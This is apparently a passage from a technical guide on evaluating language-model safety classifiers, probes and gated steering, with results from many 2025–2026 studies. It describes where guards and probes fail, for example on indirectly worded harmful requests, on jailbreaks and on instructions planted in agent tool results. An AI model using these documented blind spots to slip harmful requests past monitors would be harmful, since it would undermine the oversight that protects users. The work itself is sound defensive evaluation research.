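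*ICAT* (2026) applies the same calculation to models that generate video. It uses 72 pairs of scenes that differ in a single condition, such as whether food put into hot oil is frozen or thawed and dried, and checks whether a hazard appears in the video. One model, Veo 3.1, showed a hazard in only the risky version for 15 pairs and in only the safe version for one. Four other models never showed a hazard in either version. Because a difference of zero can mean that a system never responds, testers should publish all four counts.

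For classifiers with numeric scores, the tester can calculate the share of pairs in which the harmful item scores higher, counting ties as half. Ray (2026) did this in *What Can Be Enforced?* with 123 pairs of identically worded items. Each item contained an action proposed by an AI agent and the instruction behind it, which came from the user in the authorized version and from an untrusted tool in the unauthorized version. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher risk score in 116 pairs, for a result of 0.967. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and tied in the other 108, for a result of 0.561. The smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, gave both versions the same score in all 123 pairs, for a result of 0.5.

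Scores on matched pairs are often much lower than on ordinary test sets. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites an experiment by Schwarz in which a probe's AUROC fell to 0.59–0.69 on harmful and benign requests about the same topic. The paper's own tests include text-only baselines.

The pairs can contain shortcuts. If the harmful version is always longer, a classifier can tell the two apart by length. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reduces this risk by choosing 258 pairs of agent sessions with the same user, tools and setting. Where several pairings were possible, the researchers kept the one with the most words in common. The two sessions in a typical pair differed in length by 1% and shared 59% of their combined vocabulary. Running a word-count classifier on a new set of pairs is an easy way to check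 for such shortcuts.

Testers can also change a surface cue while keeping the harm the same. Bluntness and refusal phrases are both worth testing. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that guard verdicts vary with bluntness, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that adding a refusal phrase to the start of a reply can change a guard's verdict on whether the reply is harmful.

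Writing pairs takes time, and a tester who has only a labelled dataset can start with a quicker check from *UNMASK* (2026). It looks at items where the cue points to the wrong label. For the word "attack", these are benign items that contain it, such as questions about heart attacks. Suppose the classifier flags 18 of 100 such items and 30 of 1,000 benign items without the word. With r₁ and r₀ for these two rates, n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of items, and r for the rate over all of them,

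z = (r₁ − r₀) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)).

Here z is 7.0, far above the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The word may still not be the cause, since benign items that contain it may be harder to classify for other reasons. Replacing "attack" with another word in those items and running the classifier again would show whether the word is the cause.

### Reporting results by function and category

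An average over all pairs can hide a complete failure on one kind of language. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite for hate-speech detectors, avoids this by grouping its messages into functional tests. Each test covers one kind of language, such as hate expressed with a slur or hate quoted in order to condemn it. The results for each test show which kinds a detector handles badly.

XSTest applies the idea to requests made to language models. It has 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, including figurative language, words with two meanings, questions about historical events and questions about fictional characters' privacy. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that use similar alarming words.

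The false positive rate for each prompt type is more informative than an overall F1. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.56% on XSTest for its small guard. If that figure covers all 450 prompts, it is consistent with any false positive rate from 0% to 27%, so the false positive rate that the paper reports separately is more useful.

XSTest has only 25 prompts per type, so a classifier that flags five safe prompts of one type has an estimated false positive rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 39%. XSTest is also old enough that developers may have trained on it. Mishra and colleagues note that Latent Guard, a published probe method, includes safe XSTest prompts in its training data.

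Newer suites reduce these problems or cover other uses. OR-Bench has far more benign prompts that sound harmful. POLY-GUARD (2025) pairs rule-breaking texts with compliant rewrites. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on harmless prompts that contain several biology terms, which matters for classifiers meant to stop biological weapons. *GuardianBench* (2026) has 1,512 pairs for robots, each with a safe and an unsafe instruction in the same scene. The hazard comes from combining an instruction with a scene, either of which may be harmless by itself, so a classifier can't tell the safe case from the unsafe one by the scene alone.

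Testers should also break down detection by type of harmful input. When Fomin ran Llama Guard on the broad collection, it caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of instructions hidden in documents and emails. Its overall false positive rate was 3.0%. Someone who tested only plain requests would have expected it to miss about one attack in 40.

### When a chat guard screens an agent's actions

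Ray found a similar drop for Llama Guard 3 in a July 2026 evaluation. On 60 hand-made agent actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. On instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in an agent's tool results, it flagged 54% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' tasks. The false-block rates are nearly equal, so a stricter threshold for flagging can't explain the lower detection.

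The samples are small. AgentDojo supplied 35 attacker goals, so the 95% confidence interval for the 54% figure runs from about 38% to 70%. If roughly half of the 60 hand-made actions were violations, a 31-point gap would still be unlikely by chance.

Ray attributes the drop to Llama Guard's policy, whose categories describe harmful content and only partly cover what an agent must not do. Missing context probably contributed too. The guard received each AgentDojo instruction as a bare sentence, without the tool result that contained it. An instruction to send money may be proper if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from a stranger's email, and no classifier could tell which from the sentence alone. The result by itself therefore isn't evidence of a shortcut. Repeating the test with the source of each instruction included, as in Ray's 123 pairs, would show how many misses came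 from the missing context.

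## Measuring what the classifier catches that the model would have answered

A safety classifier usually protects a model that already refuses many harmful requests. If the classifier flags a request that the model would have refused, the user gets a refusal either way. If it misses a request that the model would have answered, the user gets a harmful reply. The ordinary true positive rate (recall) weights both kinds of request equally.

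Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100.

| | Flagged, of the 900 refused | Flagged, of the 100 answered | Overall recall | Harmful replies that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | – | – | – | 100 |
| Classifier A | 880 | 20 | 90% | 80 |
| Classifier B | 620 | 80 | 70% | 20 |

Classifier A has the higher recall, but B stops four times as many harmful replies. If r is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and h_ref and h_ans are the classifier's recall on refused and answered requests,

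overall recall = r × h_ref + (1 − r) × h_ans

share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply = (1 − r) × (1 − h_ans).

The second formula doesn't contain h_ref. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, a classifier with 90% overall recall could be catching all of the harmful requests the model answers, or none of them.

Similarly, a false alarm hurts the user only if the model would have answered the benign request. Models answer most benign requests, so the ordinary false positive rate needs little correction.

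### Splitting the test set by the model's replies

Sripad Karne turned this argument into a test in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Send each harmful request to the unprotected model several times. Karne collected eight replies per request.
2. Have a judge label each reply as "complied", "refused" or "deflected", where a deflection engages with the request but gives no usable help.
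3. Count a request as answered if at least one of its replies complied, and as refused otherwise.
4. Set each classifier's threshold on benign traffic. Karne chose thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts.
5. Report recall on the refused requests, recall on the answered ones, and the first figure divided by the second, which is the refused-to-answered ratio.

A ratio above 1 means the classifier is better at catching requests the model already refuses than requests it would answer. The ratio needs to appear beside the recall figures, because a program that flagged 1% of requests at random would have a ratio of 1 but stop almost nothing.

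A simpler measure is the share of the protected system's refusals that come from the guard rather than the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report this share in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. It was 0% when the harmful text was in a form the guard couldn't read, 41% to 45% when the guard received disguised requests as text, and 99% when the researchers gave the guard the plain request behind the disguise, which no real guard would receive. This measure needs no extra replies from the model, but it counts every request the guard blocks, including those the model would have refused anyway. The tester has to run the model without the guard to identify those.

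### Seven classifiers on refused and answered requests

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Two language models checked that the aim stayed the same across versions. Two people then checked a sample of 100 requests and agreed in 97% and 100% of cases. They usually identified the indirect version correctly, but often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt ones.

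The protected model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. In the indirect cases, it might have been answering a milder question, so two annotators compared 200 of its replies with the original requests. One annotator labelled 198 replies and rated them all harmful, and the other rated 194 of 200 harmful.

The table shows how four guards and three probes performed on the indirect versions. The linear probe uses the activations at one position in the prompt, while the attention probe learns which positions matter most. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples.

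| Classifier | AUROC | Recall, 307 refused | Recall, 340 answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

All seven classifiers flagged requests the model refused more often than requests it answered. Separating the two groups also changes which classifier looks better. The attention probe flagged 45% of all the indirect requests and Qwen3Guard flagged 40%, but Qwen3Guard flagged more of the requests that the model answered.

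Testing Llama Guard 3 only on bluntly worded requests would have given a misleading 94% recall. The guard flagged about 608 of the 647 blunt versions, but the model answered only 12 of the 647, and the guard caught six of those, so about 1% of its flags prevented a harmful reply. On the indirect versions, the model answered 340 requests, of which the guard caught 14 and missed 326.

Much of that drop comes from the wording, since the guard's recall on refused requests also fell, from 95% to 26%. The ratio of 6.4 measures a further gap between requests within the indirect set. The answered requests could have been about milder topics, which guards flag less often. To check this, Karne split the results into eight categories of harm. The ratio for the four guards together stayed above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88.

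Allowing more false positives doesn't remove the gap either. At a 10% false positive rate, the four guards' average ratio was still 1.7, and they passed more than a third of the requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

Karne attributes this to shortcut learning, in which the model and the classifiers both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Gemma's activations support this explanation for the probes. Karne measured how strongly the activations pointed in the direction typical of harmful prompts, in standard deviations above the benign average. Among the indirect requests, those the model refused averaged 3.1 and those it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, so it passed most of the requests the model answered.

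To test a guard in the same way, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between those for indirect and blunt wording, leaving the text unchanged. The share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A shift calculated only from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while random shifts of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that wording directly affects the verdict, though it comes from one guard and one kind of change.

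### Combining classifiers

In Karne's test, the best pair of classifiers missed only slightly fewer requests than the best single classifier did at the same false positive rate. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers on the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The best single classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. The best pair missed 108 when each classifier kept its own threshold, but raised the false positive rate to 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

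When two classifiers shared a 1% budget, the best pair missed 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. All seven together missed 184. Averaging two classifiers' scores, rather than flagging whatever either one flagged, helped in only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

The shared limit on false alarms explains more of the disappointing result than the blind spot that Karne concludes the classifiers share. To keep false alarms at 1% in total, each classifier in a pair needs a stricter threshold and so misses more by itself. Even if the misses in the best pair had been independent, the pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Karne's conclusion does have some support, since 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than expected by chance.

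Different kinds of classifiers can overlap much less in what they miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates on 560 AI agent actions that should be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

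A layer's recall on its own was also a poor predictor of what it added. When Yang included an extra set of rules for cloud computing, the rule layer on its own missed 20% fewer cases, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. The cases didn't include attackers who adapt to the gates, so the near-independence of rules and judges may not hold against someone who knows the rules.

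### Retraining a guard on several wordings

Retraining helped more than combining classifiers. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested them on the other 197. The model answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. Karne reset each version's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on WildChat. The last column shows average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

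| Training examples | Recall, answered requests | False positives, indirect harmless requests | False positives, XSTest | Recall, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
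| The same, with alarming but harmless requests and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

All but the first two versions were trained on several wordings of each harmful request, and their recall on answered requests rose to at least 88%. The version whose training data had indirect wording only in harmful requests also flagged 16.1% of harmless requests worded indirectly. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data largely corrected this.

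When Karne added benign OR-Bench prompts as hard negatives, the usual remedy for false alarms, recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4% for the guard trained on original wording. Karne attributes the drop to the guard learning to treat indirect wording as safe, because these benign prompts are themselves indirect.

The same language model wrote the rewordings for training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from the guard learning that model's style. The gain on the 24 other sets is a more cautious estimate, at about 11 percentage points for the version trained on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings. Retraining also increased false alarms on harmless requests that contain alarming words. Even the best retrained version flagged 4.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 0.4% for the original guard.

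### The model's own refusal as a baseline

A probe that uses the protected model's activations may miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, because the model's refusals depend on those activations too. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which introduced Latent Guard, argues that a model can recognize harm even when it fails to refuse. On harmful requests that Llama 2 Chat accepted, the paper reports that Latent Guard was right 93.9% of the time and Llama Guard 3 only 45.5%. If this held generally, a probe could catch the harmful requests that the model would answer. But Karne measured only 24% recall for Latent Guard on answered requests, which suggests that the result doesn't hold generally.

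Mishra and colleagues tested the idea on 15 models in October 2026. They compared 38 combinations of probe type, training data and position in the prompt, using 1,712 harmful and 536 benign prompts whose wording tends to mislead a classifier. They counted a model's refusal of a harmful prompt as a hit and its refusal of a benign one as a false alarm. They then set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused, and checked whether the probe or the model caught more harmful prompts.

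The model catches a share r of the harmful prompts, because its refusals are its hits. The probe catches r × h_ref + (1 − r) × h_ans, the overall recall from the start of this section. Its gain over the model is the difference:

gain = r × h_ref + (1 − r) × h_ans − r

gain = −r × (1 − h_ref) + (1 − r) × h_ans.

The first term is the loss from refused prompts that the probe misses, and the second is the benefit from answered prompts that it catches. The next table applies the formula to Latent Guard on two of the 15 models, using probe input from just before the model writes its reply.

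| Model | r | h_ref | h_ans | Lost | Gained | Gain over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.27 | −0.02 | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.08 | +0.04 | −0.03 |

Llama-3-8B refuses most harmful prompts by itself, so the probe has more to lose and less to gain.

The comparison shows whether the probe detects harm better than the model's behaviour does, but it doesn't measure the benefit of running the probe in addition to the model. An operator who runs both keeps the model's refusals, so the loss disappears and the benefit is (1 − r) × h_ans, though there are some extra false alarms.

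### Whether activations add anything to the text

The probe's results depended heavily on where it took its input. Chat software adds a few fixed symbols after the user's request, so a probe can use the activations at the end of the request or those just before the reply. At the end of the request, the published version of Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models' refusals caught 32%. Latent Guard did worse than the refusals on 13 of the 15 models and better on none.

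Probes did better at that position when trained on more data, but so did classifiers that used only the text. The table compares several of them after training on the same 4,000 labelled prompts. The word-count classifier gives more weight to unusual words, and the embedding classifiers use a list of numbers that a separate language model computes from the text.

| Classifier | Input | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
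|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network | Activations | 0.81 | 36% |
| Word counts | Text | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear embedding classifier | Text | 0.79 | 33% |
| Embedding neural network | Text | 0.81 | 35% |

Access to the model's internals therefore gave almost no overall advantage at this position. The linear probe did better on one kind of prompt, harmful requests accompanied by a justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's. Llama Guard 3, which had its own training data, caught 40% of all the harmful prompts.

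When Latent Guard took its input just before the reply, it caught a median of 44% across the 15 models, compared with a median of 32% for the models' own refusals. The median improvement within individual models was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. It differs from the 12-point gap between 44% and 32% because those two medians were taken separately.

### Whether a probe follows harm or the plan to refuse

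Just before a model replies, its activations also reflect whether it is about to refuse. A probe trained on those activations could score well by detecting the coming refusal instead of the harm. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show which one the probe detects, because models tend to refuse harmful prompts.

Mishra and colleagues distinguish probes that respond to harm from probes that respond to the model's planned refusal by using prompts on which two models disagree. Suppose model A refuses prompt x and answers prompt y, while model B does the opposite. If both models' probes respond only to harm, they should rank the two prompts in the same order. If they respond to the planned refusal, each probe should give a higher score to the prompt its own model refuses.

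Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's probe separates the prompts that A refused from those that it answered, counting only prompts on which A and B disagree. Let π_BA be the same figure for B's probe. The statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both probes rank x above y, A's AUROC is 1 and B's is 0, so Π is 0. If each probe ranks its own model's refusal higher, both AUROCs are 1 and Π is 1. Any score that is the same for both models, such as a text classifier's, has a Π of exactly 0, because every pair in the right order for A is in the wrong order for B.

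On a set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the probability that the model's first word would begin a refusal had a Π of 0.45. So the probe mostly followed the request at the earlier position, but followed the model's own decision to a considerable degree at the later one. However, a plan to refuse shared by all the models would also give a Π of 0.

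The same pattern appeared across all 38 probes on the misleading prompts. Every probe with a Π of at least 0.25 caught more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, by a median of 4 to 10 points. Probes with a Π of 0.18 or less had median gains of at most about 3 points, and no probe had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25.

Mishra and colleagues discount the 44% result for this reason and two others. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so evasive replies and refusals worded differently counted as answers. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method labelled as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Much of the probe's gain may therefore come from recognizing refusals that the phrase list missed. The audit didn't specifically sample replies that the probe had flagged, though, and in a separate sample of 12 flagged replies, three or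 four complied fully.

The other reason is that the linear probe's advantage shrank with more training examples, whereas a probe that detects harm should improve with more examples labelled for harm. Its median gain over the refusals fell from 8 points with 200 examples to 3 points with 1,000, and with 4,000 it caught slightly fewer harmful prompts than the model did. Its Π also fell, which suggests that its advantage had come from the refusal decision and that the extra training moved it away from that decision.

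These results also weaken the claim that probes are robust to jailbreaks. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, a probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreaks that the model had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the benign prompts with misleading wording, so much of the apparent robustness came from flagging unusual wording, whether or not the prompt was harmful.

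### Classifiers that are separate from the model

A separate classifier can do much better on answered requests. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text with a probability. At the same false-alarm rate, Jev caught 67% of the harmful prompts, including 52% of those that the models answered. Latent Guard caught 18% of the answered prompts, even at its better position. The company behind Jev hasn't published the model's size or training data, so outsiders can't check whether it was trained on some of the test prompts.

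In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that refuses few harmful requests. The model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts without Jev and 17 with it. The published counts imply that Jev caught 510 of the 527 answered prompts (97%) and 188 of the 193 refused ones (97%), so the ratio of the two catch rates is about 1.

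Ordinary recall would have been a good guide in this case. But most of the prompts were blunt, and the test allowed a much higher false positive rate than Karne's. Refusals on the 250 safe XSTest prompts rose from 3 to 27. The result shows that the gap between refused and answered prompts isn't inevitable, but not how Jev would do on indirect wording at a 1% false positive rate.

A separate model also costs more to run than a probe, which uses activations that the protected model already computes. Anthropic estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would increase running costs by about 25%.

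### Why catches on refused requests can still matter

Recall on answered requests measures what a classifier adds as long as the model keeps refusing the requests it refused in the test. But those refusals can fail, for example after a new jailbreak or an update that weakens the model's safety training. The classifier is then the only protection against requests the model used to refuse.

Even a small failure in the model's refusals can make this backup valuable. On Karne's blunt requests, Llama Guard 3 caught six of the 12 that the model answered and 95% of the 635 that the model refused. If the model instead answered a random 1% of those 635, the guard would stop about six more harmful replies, doubling the total. This assumes the guard would still catch 95% of the newly answered requests, which is optimistic if the same change in wording defeats both the model and the guard.

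Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, make the general point with a formula. If the first layer misses a share p₁ of harmful inputs, adding a second layer reduces the total that gets through by

p₁ × (1 − share of those misses that the second layer also misses).

A second layer helps whenever it catches anything the first one misses, though overlap between the two reduces the benefit. For Llama Guard 3 on the indirect requests, p₁ is 340 / 647, or 52.6%, and the guard misses 95.9% of those, so it lowers the rate of harmful replies by about 2.2 percentage points. An operator should therefore look at recall on answered requests to judge the present benefit, and at recall on refused requests to judge the guard's value as a backup.

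### When the model, the judge or the number of samples changes

The ratio depends on which requests the protected model answers. Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the protected model, which answered 482 of the indirect requests instead of 340. The guards' scores and thresholds stayed the same, but Llama Guard 3's ratio fell from 6.4 to 3.4 and Qwen3Guard's from 2.1 to 1.4. A published ratio therefore can't be applied to another model, or even to a new version of the same one.

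Repeating the split after a model update requires only new replies and their labels for a text guard, because its scores on the requests don't change. Karne's test would need about 15,500 of these labeled replies. A probe also needs new scores, since an update can change the activations it depends on. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated such changes by adding small amounts of noise to the numbers that represent each text. A shift of about one degree reduced their classifiers' AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, and 72% of the resulting errors had high confidence. The noise was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how much a real update would harm a probe's performance, but it is a good reason to retest the probe after each update.

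The count also depends on how replies are judged. Karne's two annotators agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.95) but only moderately with the language model that labelled the replies (0.60 and 0.63). In most disagreements, the model labelled the reply a deflection and the annotators labelled it compliance, so some requests in the refused set belong in the answered set. Using a list of refusal phrases can cause the opposite error, where replies that give no harmful help are counted as answers. Only 10% of the "answers" that Mishra and colleagues audited gave harmful help, whereas Cognetti and Krishnamachari, who also used a phrase list, found harmful content in 34 of 40. The models and prompts differed, so a tester can't assume either figure and should read a sample of the replies.

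Which requests count as answered depends on how many replies the tester samples for each. If a model complies with a request in a share c of its replies, the chance of seeing at least one compliant reply in k attempts is 1 − (1 − c)^k. For c = 5%, that is 5% with one reply, 34% with eight and 92% with 50. Testing with one reply therefore leaves in the refused set many requests that a persistent user could get answered. A tester who cares about the average user can instead weight each request by the share of its replies that complied, which avoids choosing a cutoff.

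## Judging steering and other interventions that act on a detection

A classifier protects users only if its flags change what happens next. A canned refusal always does this, because it replaces the reply. Steering may be too weak to change the reply, and an agent that receives a warning may swap one unsafe action for another. Papers often report only the end result, such as the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. That figure depends on both the classifier and the intervention, so a tester must measure each separately to know which needs improvement.

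### How detection and outcome combine

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply from the complete system, and the over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the system refuses. For agents, testers also measure task completion, because an agent can fail at a task without refusing it.

The attack success rate depends on the gate's true positive rate, but only on requests the model would otherwise answer. Let a be the share of harmful requests that the model answers by itself, h_ans the gate's recall on those requests, and e the share of flagged ones for which the intervention prevents a harmful reply. Then

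attack success rate = a × (1 − h_ans × e).

The over-refusal rate depends on the false positive rate in the same way. If the model refuses a share b of benign requests by itself, the gate flags a share f of the rest, and the intervention turns a share e_b of those into refusals,

over-refusal rate = b + (1 − b) × f × e_b.

Both formulas assume that the intervention never makes the model answer something it would have refused.

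Suppose the model would answer 100 harmful requests, and an intervention stops 60% of the ones a gate flags. If the gate's true positive rate on these requests is 0.95, it flags 95 and the intervention stops 57. But if the 0.95 was measured on a test set full of requests the model refuses anyway, the gate's true positive rate on answered requests may be only 0.40. It would then flag 40, and the intervention would stop 24.

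| Gate's recall on answered requests | Intervention works on | Harmful replies stopped | Stopped with a canned refusal instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 57 | 95 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 24 | 40 |
| 0.60 | 95% | 57 | 60 |

The systems in the first and last rows stop the same number of harmful replies but need different fixes. A stronger intervention would stop up to 38 more replies in the first system but at most three more in the last, so the last system needs a better gate.

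A weak intervention also hides some false alarms. If the gate wrongly flags 5 of 100 benign requests and steering turns 60% of those into refusals, users get 3 extra refusals. An operator who then strengthens the steering will see over-refusal rise, although the gate hasn't changed.

An intervention's success rate has to be measured on flagged requests that the model would have answered without it. If a model already refuses 90% of harmful requests and steering makes it refuse 60% of the rest, total refusals rise to 96%. Treating 96% as the steering's success rate, which is 60%, would badly overestimate it.

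### Testing the gate and the model on the same prompts

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), another version of the *ConceptGuard* paper, measures the gate by its true positive rate and false positive rate. It measures the model by two corresponding rates, the attack safety rate described earlier and an "overblocking rate", which is the share of safe prompts the model refuses or evades.

Their gate uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, some of which respond to recognizable topics such as crime. They kept 134 features that responded to meaningful content in harmful prompts and tried several rules for combining them. The best rule flags a prompt if at least eight of these features are strongly active on the same token. They tested it on 250 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 250 safe ones written by GPT-4.1, with the requests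 reworded as indirect questions.

| System | Harmful prompts refused or flagged | Safe prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no gate | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Eight features on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Any one feature | 92.8% | 91.2% |

These rates don't show how well the gate and the model work together, because that depends on how many of the same prompts they both catch. The model refused or evaded 54 of the 250 harmful prompts, and the eight-feature gate flagged 197. If the gate flagged all 54 of those, it caught 143 of the 196 that the model let through, or 73%. If it flagged only one of them, it caught all 196. If every flagged prompt gets a canned refusal, the attack success rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 21%. The tester can find the exact rate from the existing data by counting the harmful prompts that the gate flagged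 and the model also refused or evaded.

By the same calculation, Llama Guard's recall on the answered prompts is between 22% and 50%. Even in its worst case, the eight-feature gate therefore stopped more harmful replies, but it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the safe prompts, while Llama Guard flagged none. Aswal and Hudelot also searched over many thresholds and published the setting with the largest difference between the two rates. Figures chosen this way tend to be optimistic unless the tester confirms them on new prompts.

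The paper suggests responding to a flag with either a fixed refusal or a change to the model's output probabilities that favours refusal. Its results table covers only the flags, so an operator who changes the probabilities would still have to measure how often the model then refuses.

### SafeSwitch, tested with the gate on and off

*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeSwitch and reports results for both its gate and the final behaviour. One probe estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and another estimates the probability that the model will comply. The gate multiplies these probabilities and triggers the intervention if the product exceeds 0.5.

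SafeSwitch's gate looks for harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Its positive class is therefore the harmful reply rather than the harmful request, and its F1 isn't comparable with that of an ordinary harm detector. The clearest contrast is with *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which builds a detector from a model's own tendency to refuse. The detector compares the probabilities the model assigns to openings such as "Sorry, I cannot" and "Sure, I'd be happy to help", and its harm score rises as refusal becomes more likely. Its average F1 on five datasets of harmful and benign content ranged from 78.6% to 86.1% across eight models. But a request that the model is certain to refuse gets a high score from this detector and a low one from SafeSwitch. Used as a gate, the detector could keep that F1 while mostly flagging requests that the model would have refused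 anyway.

When SafeSwitch's gate fires, the system adds a set of weights, the "refusal head", to the model's last step, which converts activations into probabilities for the next word. Han and colleagues trained these weights on refusals with explanations. The rest of the model stays the same.

The probes had an F1 above 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and above 87% on the other three models when they took their input after the model had written three tokens. They did worst on environmental crimes, financial advice and the promotion of religion. They were generally less accurate in categories where the model complied more often, which is where a gate could prevent the most harm. They also missed harmful requests hidden among harmless ones, and falsely flagged some questions about historical events and about films or games involving crime.

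Han and colleagues tested each model unchanged, with the refusal head always on, and with the gate controlling it. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of harmful instructions, and the share of safe but alarming instructions it refused in a second benchmark.

| Model | Harmful answered: unchanged | Always on | Gated | Safe refused: unchanged | Always on | Gated |
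|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 26.5% | 63.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 29.5% | 59.5% | 38.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 21.0% | 98.0% | 44.5% |

We can use the always-on state to separate the gate's effect from the intervention's. On Llama, the refusal head alone removed 96% of the harmful replies, so e is about 0.96. The gated system removed 89%, so the gate must have flagged about 0.89 / 0.96, or 92%, of the requests that the model would have answered. The same calculation gives 88% to 92% for the other models.

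Applying it to the safe instructions reveals a weakness that the F1 doesn't show. Keeping the head always on raised Llama's refusal rate by 37 percentage points, while the gated system raised it by 11. The gate therefore flagged about 30% of the safe instructions that the head would have made the model refuse. The figure is also about 30% for Qwen and Ministral, and 45% for Yi. These are estimates, because the gated system switches the head on only after the first few tokens, which may weaken it. The effect on ordinary questions was much smaller, with accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, changing by at most 0.05 points.

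Han and colleagues say harmful output fell by more than 80%, but this is true only on SORRY-Bench. On TrustLLM, the other safety benchmark, the reductions were between 61% and 74%.

The refusal head was also trained on instructions from both TrustLLM and SORRY-Bench. When it was trained only on TrustLLM, the gated Llama model answered 29.6% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%. If the gate still flagged 92% of the requests the model would otherwise answer, the head worked on only about 53% of them. The probes' F1 score could not have revealed this weakness, because it was in the intervention.

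### Conditional activation steering

*PatchBench* chooses the gate for conditional activation steering by how well it separates harmful from benign prompts. But the gate that works best across all harmful prompts may not work best on the ones the model would answer without steering, so the tester should use those prompts to choose the gate.

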